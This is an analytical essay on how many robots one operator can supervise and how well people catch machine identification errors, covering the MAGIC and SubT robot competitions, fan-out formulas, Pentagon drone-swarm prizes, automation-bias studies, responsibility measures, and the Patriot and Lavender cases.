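The sensor operator did only a small part of the map repair. The operator looked for distortions, undid recent links until the distortions disappeared, and then suggested two places for the software to match, but never aligned the scans by hand. *Exploration and Mapping* says automatic detection gave the operators more time for this work, and calls the quality of the map the most important reason for the team's win. If that is right, automating identification helped Michigan partly by freeing the operators to work on the map.

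The measurements of this mapping work come from the operator's later re-enactment, because the team had not recorded the necessary data during the competition. The re-enactment covered about 70 minutes of phase 2, under less stressful conditions. He averaged 1.87 interactions a minute and at one point went just over five minutes without one. He added 175 links, far fewer than the software did. The map was better than the one from the competition, so he may not have worked exactly as he had then.

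The team did have competition logs for the task operator, which show an average of 4.25 interactions a minute. Most came in long bursts when something had gone wrong, with gaps of up to two minutes. That is about 850 interactions over roughly 200 minutes. Even at one second each, they would total nearly three times the 300-second allowance that Atyabi and colleagues report.

The commands in the table and seven others that turned robots into radio relays add up to 993. The total may exceed 850 because one command could give tasks to several robots. About 82% of the 993 set a destination, and only 23, or 2%, ordered a neutralisation. Olson and colleagues explain that the operator mostly chose destinations to bring robots back to places where their maps could be matched, or to position them for a neutralisation. They think software that planned for map-matching as well as exploration would have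 removed much of this work.

Counting commands gives only a rough measure of the operators' workload. A route with five points counts as five interactions, even if the operator thought of it as one decision. An operator who spends two minutes anxiously watching a hostile person approach a robot adds nothing to the count. Olson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Because the organisers never released the judges' data, outsiders can't compare Michigan's workload with that of the other teams.

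### How the other finalists divided the work

The other teams had fewer robots, although the sources differ on how many. *Exploration and Mapping* gives seven each for Pennsylvania and RASR, six for Cappadocia and five for MAGICian. Pennsylvania's own reports give nine, and RASR's gives eight. *Exploration and Mapping* argues that a smaller team could succeed with less automation, because its operators could recognise hazards on video.

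Pennsylvania comes closest to that description. Lee (2014) explains in *UPenn Multi-Robot Unmanned Vehicle System (MAGIC)* that extreme lighting and partly hidden objects made automatic recognition unreliable, so the team gave its operator as much visual information as possible. Each robot carried a forward camera and a second camera pointed at a curved mirror for a 360-degree view. The operator's main screen showed two robots at a time and enlarged images of the red patches the software had picked out, best match first. The operator could click on a patch to confirm it as a bomb or start tracking it.

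The operator also did some of the searching. If something suspicious flashed past, the operator could review the last five seconds of a robot's images. The software's ranking guided the operator's attention, but the operator could still notice a bomb that the software had ranked low, which was much less likely in Michigan's system. This required one person's attention for most of the mission. Lee acknowledges that information overload becomes harder to avoid as the number of robots grows.

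Pennsylvania's cameras tracked moving people automatically, a step that Michigan left to its operators. Starting the tracking took only a click on the person in the camera view.

Pennsylvania neutralised eight objects in the first two phases, against Michigan's twelve. This comparison doesn't show whether automatic detection caused the difference, because the teams also differed in their maps, radios and number of robots. Butzke and colleagues say they had little time for testing before the competition, though some team members hid objects on a practice course for the others to find.

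RASR had the most ambitious plan for identifying people. Lacaze describes software that combined laser and camera data to classify stationary objects and people. Each robot tracked the people it could see, and the robots shared their labels so that a civilian or referee who walked out of one robot's view would keep the same label in another's. The system also mapped the probabilities of where a hostile person might walk next. Robots used this map to avoid cutting corners too tightly or entering a room without first checking the entrance. When it was time to neutralise somebody, the operator saw video from both robots with a frame already drawn around the person.

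Lacaze believes that RASR used less operator time than any other finalist, but nobody can confirm this without the scores. A low figure could also reflect a power failure in the equipment that turned the team's antenna. The failure limited radio coverage to phase 1, so operators could not have spent much time directing the robots after that. A separate fault with satellite-navigation data made it harder to locate objects. RASR's design was the most automated among these teams, but it is also one of the least tested, because Lacaze describes how the classifier was meant to work without reporting how many people it labelled correctly.

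MAGICian, which placed fourth according to *WAMbot* (Boeing, Boulton and colleagues, 2012), had the fewest robots of any team. Its robots could still send images only slowly and only on request, according to a description quoted in ADM's *New tricks from MAGICian* (2010), so the team developed its own vision software to detect objects. Its disruptors carried the laser on a camera that could pan and tilt, so an operator could see whether the beam was on the target.

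How these teams divided the work depended on their communications as well as their number of robots. MAGICian had only five robots but needed software to search because its images arrived slowly. Pennsylvania had nine and kept a person looking at pictures, which its Wi-Fi made possible. Michigan had fourteen robots and slow radios, so automatic detection was nearly unavoidable, at least for stationary bombs.

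## How many robots one person can supervise

Michigan's two operators had fourteen robots, or seven each. To estimate whether one person can manage that many, engineers use fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise effectively.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use two times to calculate how many robots one person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long one intervention takes, including the time the operator spends looking at the screen and working out what the robot needs. The same intervention would count as longer in this formula than in MAGIC's penalty, which covered only the operator's input.

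Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. Once the operator has dealt with it, there are 60 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time for six other robots at 10 seconds each. Counting the first robot makes seven:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7

With seven robots, the operator has no spare time, because seven interactions fill the whole 70-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would allow 49 seconds of work per cycle, enough for four robots.

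### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The basic formula also leaves out waiting. Two robots may need help at once, so one has to queue. Or a robot may need help without the operator noticing, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness. They add both delays to the interaction time. If the delays come to 20 seconds, the team shrinks to three:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60 ÷ (10 + 20) + 1 = 3

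The denominator in their paper is IT(WTI) + WT, where the parentheses mean that the interaction time, IT, includes WTI, not that the two are multiplied. WTI is the time a robot waits while the operator is already working on its problem. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) gives the same formula without WTI.

This correction makes more sense for lost awareness than for queues. While a robot's problem goes unnoticed, the operator may not be helping any robot, so that time is wasted. But a robot waits in a queue because the operator is busy with another robot, and the formula already includes that time as the other robot's interaction time. Counting it twice probably makes the estimated number of robots too low. Cummings and Mitchell present their version as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction of an exact number.

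### When the formula applies

Both versions apply to robots that are alike, work at a distance from the operator and are independent. Crandall and colleagues define independence strictly, to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's.

Michigan's robots met neither condition. The team's software could give a task to whichever robot was free, so one robot could cover for another that was stuck. The robots also shared a map, so an error by one could distort it for all of them. Such dependence can make a team either easier or harder to supervise than the formula implies.

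For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check, for each robot, whether the operator has time to deal with all the others before that robot needs attention again. Suppose a team has six of the robots from the example and one that can work alone for only 30 seconds, perhaps because it is following a moving person. The other six need 60 seconds of attention in total, so the team is too big for one operator.

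Neglect time also depends on the surroundings and on what counts as acceptable performance. A robot can work alone for longer in an open hall than in a cluttered one, and for longer if its commander will tolerate worse results. The choice of performance measure matters a great deal for identification. A robot that covers ground well but misses every bomb has a long neglect time if the measure is ground covered, and a much shorter one if the measure is bombs found.

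### How false alarms shrink the team

If a person has to look at every suspected threat, each false alarm ends a robot's neglect time early. The robot in the example needs help once for every 60 seconds it works alone. If its detector also raises two false alarms in that time, it needs the operator three times, and its average neglect time falls to 20 seconds.

The table extends this example, with invented numbers. Each look takes 10 seconds, and the team sizes are rounded down.

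| False alarms from each robot | Average neglect time | Robots per operator, no waiting | Robots per operator, 20 seconds of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 7 | 3 |
| One every 10 minutes | 55 seconds | 6 | 2 |
| One a minute | 30 seconds | 4 | 2 |
| One every 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, which includes waiting time, the operator can again supervise only one robot, even though the robot drives itself as well as before. Better driving software would not help much, because most interruptions now come from the detector.

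If a better display let the operator dismiss a false alarm in two seconds, the average interaction in the last row would take under five seconds, and one operator could supervise five robots instead of three without any of them having to wait. A stricter detector would also allow a larger team by raising fewer false alarms, but it would miss more bombs. If a person has to check what the detector finds, its sensitivity therefore helps determine how many robots that person can supervise.

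The other way to keep the robot team large is to let the machine act on its own identification of a threat unless somebody objects, as Michigan did when sending out its disruptors. The operator can then still supervise seven robots, without having to stop for each suspected bomb. That is possible only because the operator doesn't have to check each identification, so some of the machine's mistakes may go unnoticed.

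### Tests with simulated robots

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones started with assigned targets and routes, so the participants mostly had to replan when something changed. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes and one with thirteen.

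Each participant had one of four levels of computer help. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. This was on-the-loop control of the use of force, and it should have left operators plenty of time.

Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, happened because operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. Putting the measured waits into the formula cut the estimated team size by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of help. The reduction was 36% even when the computer did the firing.

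More advice did not always help. Participants whose software warned them of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each level of help, so the percentages are rough, but an operator might do the same with a screen full of suspected bombs.

Crandall and Cummings compared the formulas with the team size that worked best in an experiment. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. Whenever a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying the object on video.

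The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six or eight also lost more robots than teams of two or four. The best size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. Operators with larger teams were worse at choosing which robot to help next.

None of the four prediction methods gave that answer consistently. The basic formula gave higher estimates when it used times measured in larger teams, because neglect time was longer in those teams. People with eight robots left them alone for longer than people with two, who kept interfering with them. The version with waiting times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, which would make sense if it counts some of the waiting twice.

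Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also criticises the older formulas for mixing up what the robot can do with how the person behaves, and finds them overly optimistic. But when Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, used a related method to predict how well 23 people would manage three robots, people did much better than predicted in the hardest missions, because they found ways of coping that the method had not allowed for. A fan-out figure is useful for showing what limits a team, but I wouldn't use one to decide how many robots to deploy.

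### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, or SubT, used real robots and a task much like MAGIC's. Teams sent robots into tunnels, underground buildings and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors. The final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Kentucky. A team scored a point each time it correctly identified an object and reported its position to within five metres.

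The organisers let teams submit 40 reports for 20 hidden objects in the earlier rounds, but only 45 reports for 40 objects in the final, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). A team could therefore make at most five mistakes in the final and still earn every point.

Unlike MAGIC's rules, which discouraged the use of human time, SubT's rules discouraged false alarms, so teams had a reason to have a person check what the machines found. The team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had its operator review every detection before submitting it. The operator compared the robot's picture with the object's position on the map.

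The CSIRO team had the false-alarm problem described above. Its detectors had to work in unfamiliar places, and they could find enough objects only if the team accepted many false alarms. Sending all of these back would have overwhelmed the operator. For the final, the team added software on the robots that tracked each detected object's position. This greatly reduced the number of candidates the robots sent back, without making the detectors stricter. CSIRO tied for the top score and came second on a tie-break.

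Robinson and colleagues, most of them from CSIRO, then used the same system to measure what an operator adds. They studied sixteen missions, including four hour-long cave runs that the team had already recorded. In those runs, the team correctly reported 16 of 44 objects. The robots detected 14 of the 16, and the operator found the other two by inspecting the map.

The other twelve missions were a controlled experiment at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. Each lasted 30 minutes and used three or four ground robots, with sixteen objects to find. As in SubT, each team had a single operator. Two experts, each with about a hundred earlier runs, took turns in the role. In half the missions the operator could redirect the robots at any time, and in the other half the robots explored by themselves.

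The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator directing them and 81 by themselves. They also covered about 11% more ground with an operator. The advantage varied by course. On one, an extra obstacle left a narrow gap that stopped the autonomous robots, but an operator got the robots past it. On another, the autonomous robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the robots with an operator.

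The "full robot autonomy" in the paper's title applied only to exploration. In the autonomous missions, a person still had to confirm each detection before it scored, because the detectors raised so many false alarms. The difference between 90 and 81 therefore measures how much it helps to have a person steering. The experiment did not test whether the machines could identify objects without a person.

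Steering may have slowed identification. Operators who were also directing robots took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots explored alone. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to score it, compared with 31 seconds.

Some of that gap may come from the experiment's design. Each operator did the assisted mission first, so they had already seen the course when the autonomous one began. They also had less to do in the autonomous missions, where they could not correct a wrong label or position, and nobody had told them to be quick. Still, the waits were a minute or more with only three or four robots. A delay that long matters little when the object is a backpack in a tunnel, but a hostile person may have moved by then.

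### One order for a whole group

Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that one operator can handle four to eight semi-autonomous robots. DARPA's Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme envisaged far larger groups, with swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots supporting infantry in cities. One person who spent 10 seconds on each robot in turn could supervise all 250 only if each could work alone for more than 41 minutes.

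In a swarm, the operator gives one order to a whole group, and the robots divide the task among themselves. The operator in effect supervises a few groups, so adding robots to a group need not add to the operator's workload.

That saving applies to giving orders, but not to checking threats. Suppose each robot raises one false alarm every ten minutes, and each alarm takes 10 seconds to check. Sixty robots would then take up all the operator's time, even if they needed no orders. With more robots than that, the machines would have to identify more of the threats themselves, or some suspected threats would go unchecked.

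In January 2026 the US military offered up to $100 million in prizes to make groups of robots easier to command. It wants an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or typed order into instructions for a group of air, land and sea robots. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, runs the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes the competition as a sign that the military is looking beyond buying robots in bulk to the harder problem of commanding them.

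According to DIU (2026), companies go through increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one. Those that succeed can move straight to contracts. In the same announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, calls the human "the ethical decision maker" and says they must always understand what the system is doing and why, but this requirement does not specify who identifies the targets.

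Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes a sample order from the guidance for companies, in which an operator tells the robots to hold their position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow that order, the robots would have to decide what counts as a threat, unless a person was watching the line for them.

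The person supervising the robots might not be able to intervene. The same guidance requires the software to keep working when the radio link comes and goes. The software must also give operators a realistic picture of whether they can reach the robots, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This is sensible, because an operator who doesn't know that the link has failed will wrongly believe they can still intervene.

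Accounts of Swarm Forge, a military test that same month, differ on who identified the targets. One drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. By Auterion's account, one person attacked three targets almost at once, but the machines did not identify them.

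*Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* (The Decoder) reports that Elon Musk's companies entered the orchestrator competition, which was to run for six months in five stages. No result seems to be public yet.

### What other recent competitions reward

Drone Dominance, a competition the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with plans to spend $1 billion, rewards companies with drone orders. Judging by the winner, its first round put little weight on reducing human control. According to Shephard Media's *UK firm Skycutter comes out top in first US Drone Dominance Program*, Skycutter scored 99.3 out of 100 with a modified first-person-view drone, a type that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera.

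The second round took place in August 2026 at Fort Carson, Colorado. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes the main task as finding, fixing and finishing a target, from 15 kilometres away or at close quarters. Companies repeated part of the task in the dark, and separate tests exposed their drones to jamming and other defences. Judges considered field performance, military operators' feedback, and how well each company's factories and suppliers kept up. ExecutiveGov mentions no deduction for operator time, so a company could apparently do well even if a person found every target.

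Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the Gauntlet's winners. According to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026), 14,000 of these would come from Neros, which won the close-quarters test, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range test.

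Neros says that its drone can fly itself to "an operator-selected target", which is useful when jamming cuts the radio link. A person identifies the target, and the machine takes over for the last part of the flight. This lengthens the drone's neglect time only after the operator has found something to attack, so it does little to help one person search with many drones. Perennial claims "autonomous engagement", but it is unclear from that phrase whether a person or the machine chose the target.

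Other prizes pay for equipment and leave the division of work more open. Project G.I., a 2025 competition for uncrewed systems, had a $20 million prize pool, according to *Pentagon prize challenge seeks ‘ready-now’ uncrewed systems* (Albon, 2025). Its three missions were built around constraints that military operators had identified (NSIN, 2025). A later DIU competition offers up to $100 million for uncrewed boats that work with drones. DIU wants the boats to extend the sensing, targeting and defeat of threats. The deadline for the first round is 10 August 2026.

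Machine identification mattered most directly in a competition for low-cost sensors that spot small drones. DIU lists detection, classification and localisation among the capabilities the winning system demonstrated, along with cost, scalability and ease of connection to other equipment. Ten finalists, chosen from 115 submissions, took part in live tests during a US military exercise. MatrixSpace won $500,000, and three other companies received $100,000 each. Picking out drones is easier in at least one respect than the task in MAGIC's third phase, because the sensors did not have to tell a hostile person from a civilian walking alongside.

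## How well a supervisor catches the machine's mistakes

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms when threats are rare. In an invented example, a team of robots passes 10,000 objects, of which 20 are threats. Their detector finds 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless objects. It therefore flags 19 threats and about 100 harmless objects, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

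If the operator accepts every real threat the detector flags and 20% of the false alarms, they accept 39 objects, about half of which are harmless. The check is still worth having, because without it the robots would act against 100 harmless objects instead of 20. But the operator can't catch the threat that the detector missed, because they see only the objects it flags. Checking all 10,000 objects would take one person almost 14 hours at five seconds each.

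People who check face-recognition software make mistakes at a similar rate. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well 801 untrained volunteers caught the mistakes of four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged twelve pairs of faces, nine of which were false matches. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest security setting and 21% of those from the strictest. They also rejected a third of the genuine matches, so an operator would probably reject some real threats too.

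The table applies their rates for the strictest setting to the robots' flags.

| | Threats acted on | Harmless objects acted on | Share that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| Operator who accepts every real threat and 20% of false alarms | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Operator as accurate as the face reviewers | 13 | 21 | 62% |

The last row is only an illustration, because identifying bombs is different from matching faces. The researchers also chose the hardest false matches at each setting, and trained reviewers would probably do better. But the volunteers never saw the algorithm's result, so their mistakes came from the difficulty of the pictures and don't include any that deference to the machine might add.

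A stricter setting lets fewer false matches through, but those that remain look more like true matches. False matches are about 100 times rarer in the strictest band than in the loosest, and reviewers accept about two and a half times as large a share of them. The number of false matches that reviewers accept therefore falls about fortyfold. But reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches they see, which matters to anyone relying on them to catch the last few errors.

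Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that no empirical evidence shows that decisions improve when a person oversees an algorithm. The face study is evidence against the broadest form of that claim, since even untrained people rejected about 80% of the hardest false matches. They also rejected some genuine matches, so whether decisions improved overall depends on how much harm those rejections caused.

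### When threats are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors. People missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when it appeared in 10%, and 30% when it appeared in 1%. One explanation is that searchers who nearly always answer "absent" can start giving that answer too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

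Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening work. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as a single set, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during everyday screening than in the later review. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for a miss rate of up to 30%.

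The cancers were the same in both conditions, so harder images cannot explain the difference. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also appears in airport security officers and in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Targets can be even rarer in real searches than in the laboratory. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put target prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

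How far this applies to a robot's operator depends on the display. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening from older experiments on vigilance, in which people watched for signals that soon disappeared. A radiologist can look at an image for as long as they like. An operator checking Michigan's thumbnails at MAGIC 2010 could do much the same, while one watching live video had to notice a bomb before the robot drove past.

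The detector also changes how rare threats are for the person checking. In the opening calculation, threats make up 0.2% of the objects but 16% of the flags. That is closer to Wolfe's 10% condition, in which people missed about one target in six. An operator who missed the same share would reject about three of the 19 flagged threats. The 9,881 objects that the detector did not flag include only one threat, so an operator who is also asked to look for threats the detector missed has a far rarer target than any in Wolfe's experiment.

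### When the machine has already answered

Automation bias is a separate problem, because people may accept a machine's label even when threats are common. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as wing and tail shape.

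After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten test rounds. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

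They did so 23% of the time. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that further knowledge corrects this. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had got them all wrong.

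When the adviser was well tested, participants followed the human analyst most often. They preferred the AI only when neither adviser had finished testing.

But changing an answer can be reasonable. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone that unsure has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. The 23% therefore measures how much the advice influenced people, and only part of it is automation bias.

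A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), examines good and bad advice separately. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could check the answer.

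When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences. The paper also reports 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct.

Both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to believe because the advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count may include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

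The difference between the groups is encouraging for military training, but it could have other explanations. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and did better in practice, with 77% of answers correct against 52%. Both groups also committed to an answer before receiving any advice, whereas an operator who first sees an object with a box around it and the word "bomb" may find it harder to form an independent view.

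Kahn and colleagues could measure errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An operator would make an error of omission by letting a robot team drive past a bomb that the machine had not flagged. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better detector can therefore make a person worse at noticing the mistakes it still makes.

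### Judging a search that somebody else did

A soldier who has searched a street knows what else was there and which corners they did not reach, but an operator looking at a thumbnail knows this only if the display shows it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues that human control is meaningful only if the person has enough time to become aware of the context and decide, and that without this time the person becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design.

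The closest recent experiment comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people review code written by an AI agent. Each person did six tasks. In two the code was correct, in two it contained a mistake that an automatic check detected, and in two it contained a mistake that the check missed. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

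Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 undetected mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they had missed a mistake as when they had fixed one, so asking operators how sure they are would reveal little about which threats they have missed.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden mistakes. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Regular users of AI agents did no better than other people. This suggests that an operator needs to know how to search for bombs, and that experience with the robots is a poor substitute. But if robots do all the searching, operators may have fewer chances to learn how to do it.

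A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task in which the check had failed, but 1 of 11 when they did one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Some tasks were also much harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task.

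The experiment had no group of people who wrote the code themselves, so it cannot show how many mistakes participants missed *because* the agent had done the work. Participants could also read every line and run their own tests, while an operator with one photograph from a robot has much less information.

### How much the operator contributes

A record that a person approved an attack does not show how much that person affected the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure it. For a weapon that labels objects for an operator, their formula is:

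Human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the machine's label for an object, and Z is whether the system attacks it. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The formula is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome.

H(Z) measures how unsure an observer is about whether an attack will happen, and H(Z | Y) measures how unsure they remain after learning the machine's label. The model assumes that any remaining uncertainty comes from the human, so dividing H(Z | Y) by H(Z) gives the human's share.

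Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as threats, and the operator overturns one label in ten, in both directions. The system then attacks half the objects, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who knows the label can predict the outcome with 90% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

The operator's share is 47%. The share is 8% for an operator who overturns one label in 100, and zero for one who always agrees.

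The operator in the opening calculation, who rejects 80 of the 119 flags, has a share of about 29% across all 10,000 objects. If an analyst counted only the flagged objects, the operator's share would be 100%, because the machine's label would always be "threat" and would give an observer no information. Anyone who quotes such a number needs to state which objects it covers.

A high share is also not necessarily good. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for each object would score 100%, because the formula measures how much the outcome depends on something other than the machine's label, whether or not the operator's decisions are sensible.

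Douer and Meyer then calculate the share an ideal operator would contribute, assuming the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has independent information about each object. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. If the machine is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. An operator in that position should mostly agree with the machine, so a low share does not prove they were careless.

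The operator's share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. An operator who considers hitting a civilian much worse than the designers did has reason to override even an accurate machine.

In Douer and Meyer's model, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share of responsibility, because both can see the same information and make the final decision. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model leaves out time. This is a serious omission for on-the-loop control, where an operator who notices a mistake ten seconds late is too late to stop the attack.

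They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can leave somebody legally responsible for an outcome they barely influenced, a version of what philosophers call a responsibility gap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports a later experiment in which people's actual contribution was mostly close to the model's prediction, except when less accurate people worked with an accurate system. Better detectors will make that combination more common.

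### The Patriot and Lavender

In 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft, including a Royal Air Force Tornado, in two incidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification friend or foe system, which is meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An established practice of defaulting to automatic settings helped these errors go uncorrected.

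Their account is brief and describes a complicated series of human and machine failures, so it cannot show how much the crews' own deference contributed. Some of the human failure came earlier, when the organisation made automatic operation the norm. Kahn and colleagues similarly blame senior commanders, rather than a biased operator, when standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

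Too little trust in the machine can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people to target in Gaza, is largely about how carefully people checked its suggestions. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. According to the report, they mainly confirmed that the person was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

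The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

If the magazine's account is right, confirming that a target was a man could not have caught the most important kind of mistake, which was misidentifying him. Of 1,000 men the system suggested, about 100 would be misidentified, and the check would remove none of them. A longer look would help only if the analyst had other evidence about who each man was.

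Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and cite later reporting in the *Washington Post*. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote and do not investigate further. Even if they are right, a commander who sets the confidence threshold low enough has accepted many wrong identifications before an analyst sees any of them. The analyst may have a legal duty to verify each target, but can do so only with enough time and with evidence from outside the system.

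### Remedies

Showing operators how sure the machine is would help if they used the information well. The West Point cadets responded to a general description of the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested one as for one still in testing. Civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between the two. However, neither group saw a confidence score for a particular aircraft.

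Showing the machine's confidence score could make some mistakes harder to catch. Among the false matches in the face-recognition study, those that fooled the most people also received the highest scores from the algorithms. Marking them as near-certain would reassure reviewers about the pairs they were already most likely to get wrong. It may be safer for the operator to judge the picture before seeing the machine's label. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Judging the picture first takes longer, so an operator might do it only for objects that a robot is about to attack.

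To find what the detector missed, somebody has to look at unflagged objects. Random sampling is a poor way to do this when threats are rare. If the operator in the opening calculation checked 500 of the 9,881 unflagged objects at random, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including the missed threat, and the operator might still overlook it. Finding no threats in the 500 would still be statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or nearly 60 missed threats. It would be better to check objects that the detector came close to flagging, or places where an enemy would be likely to put a bomb.

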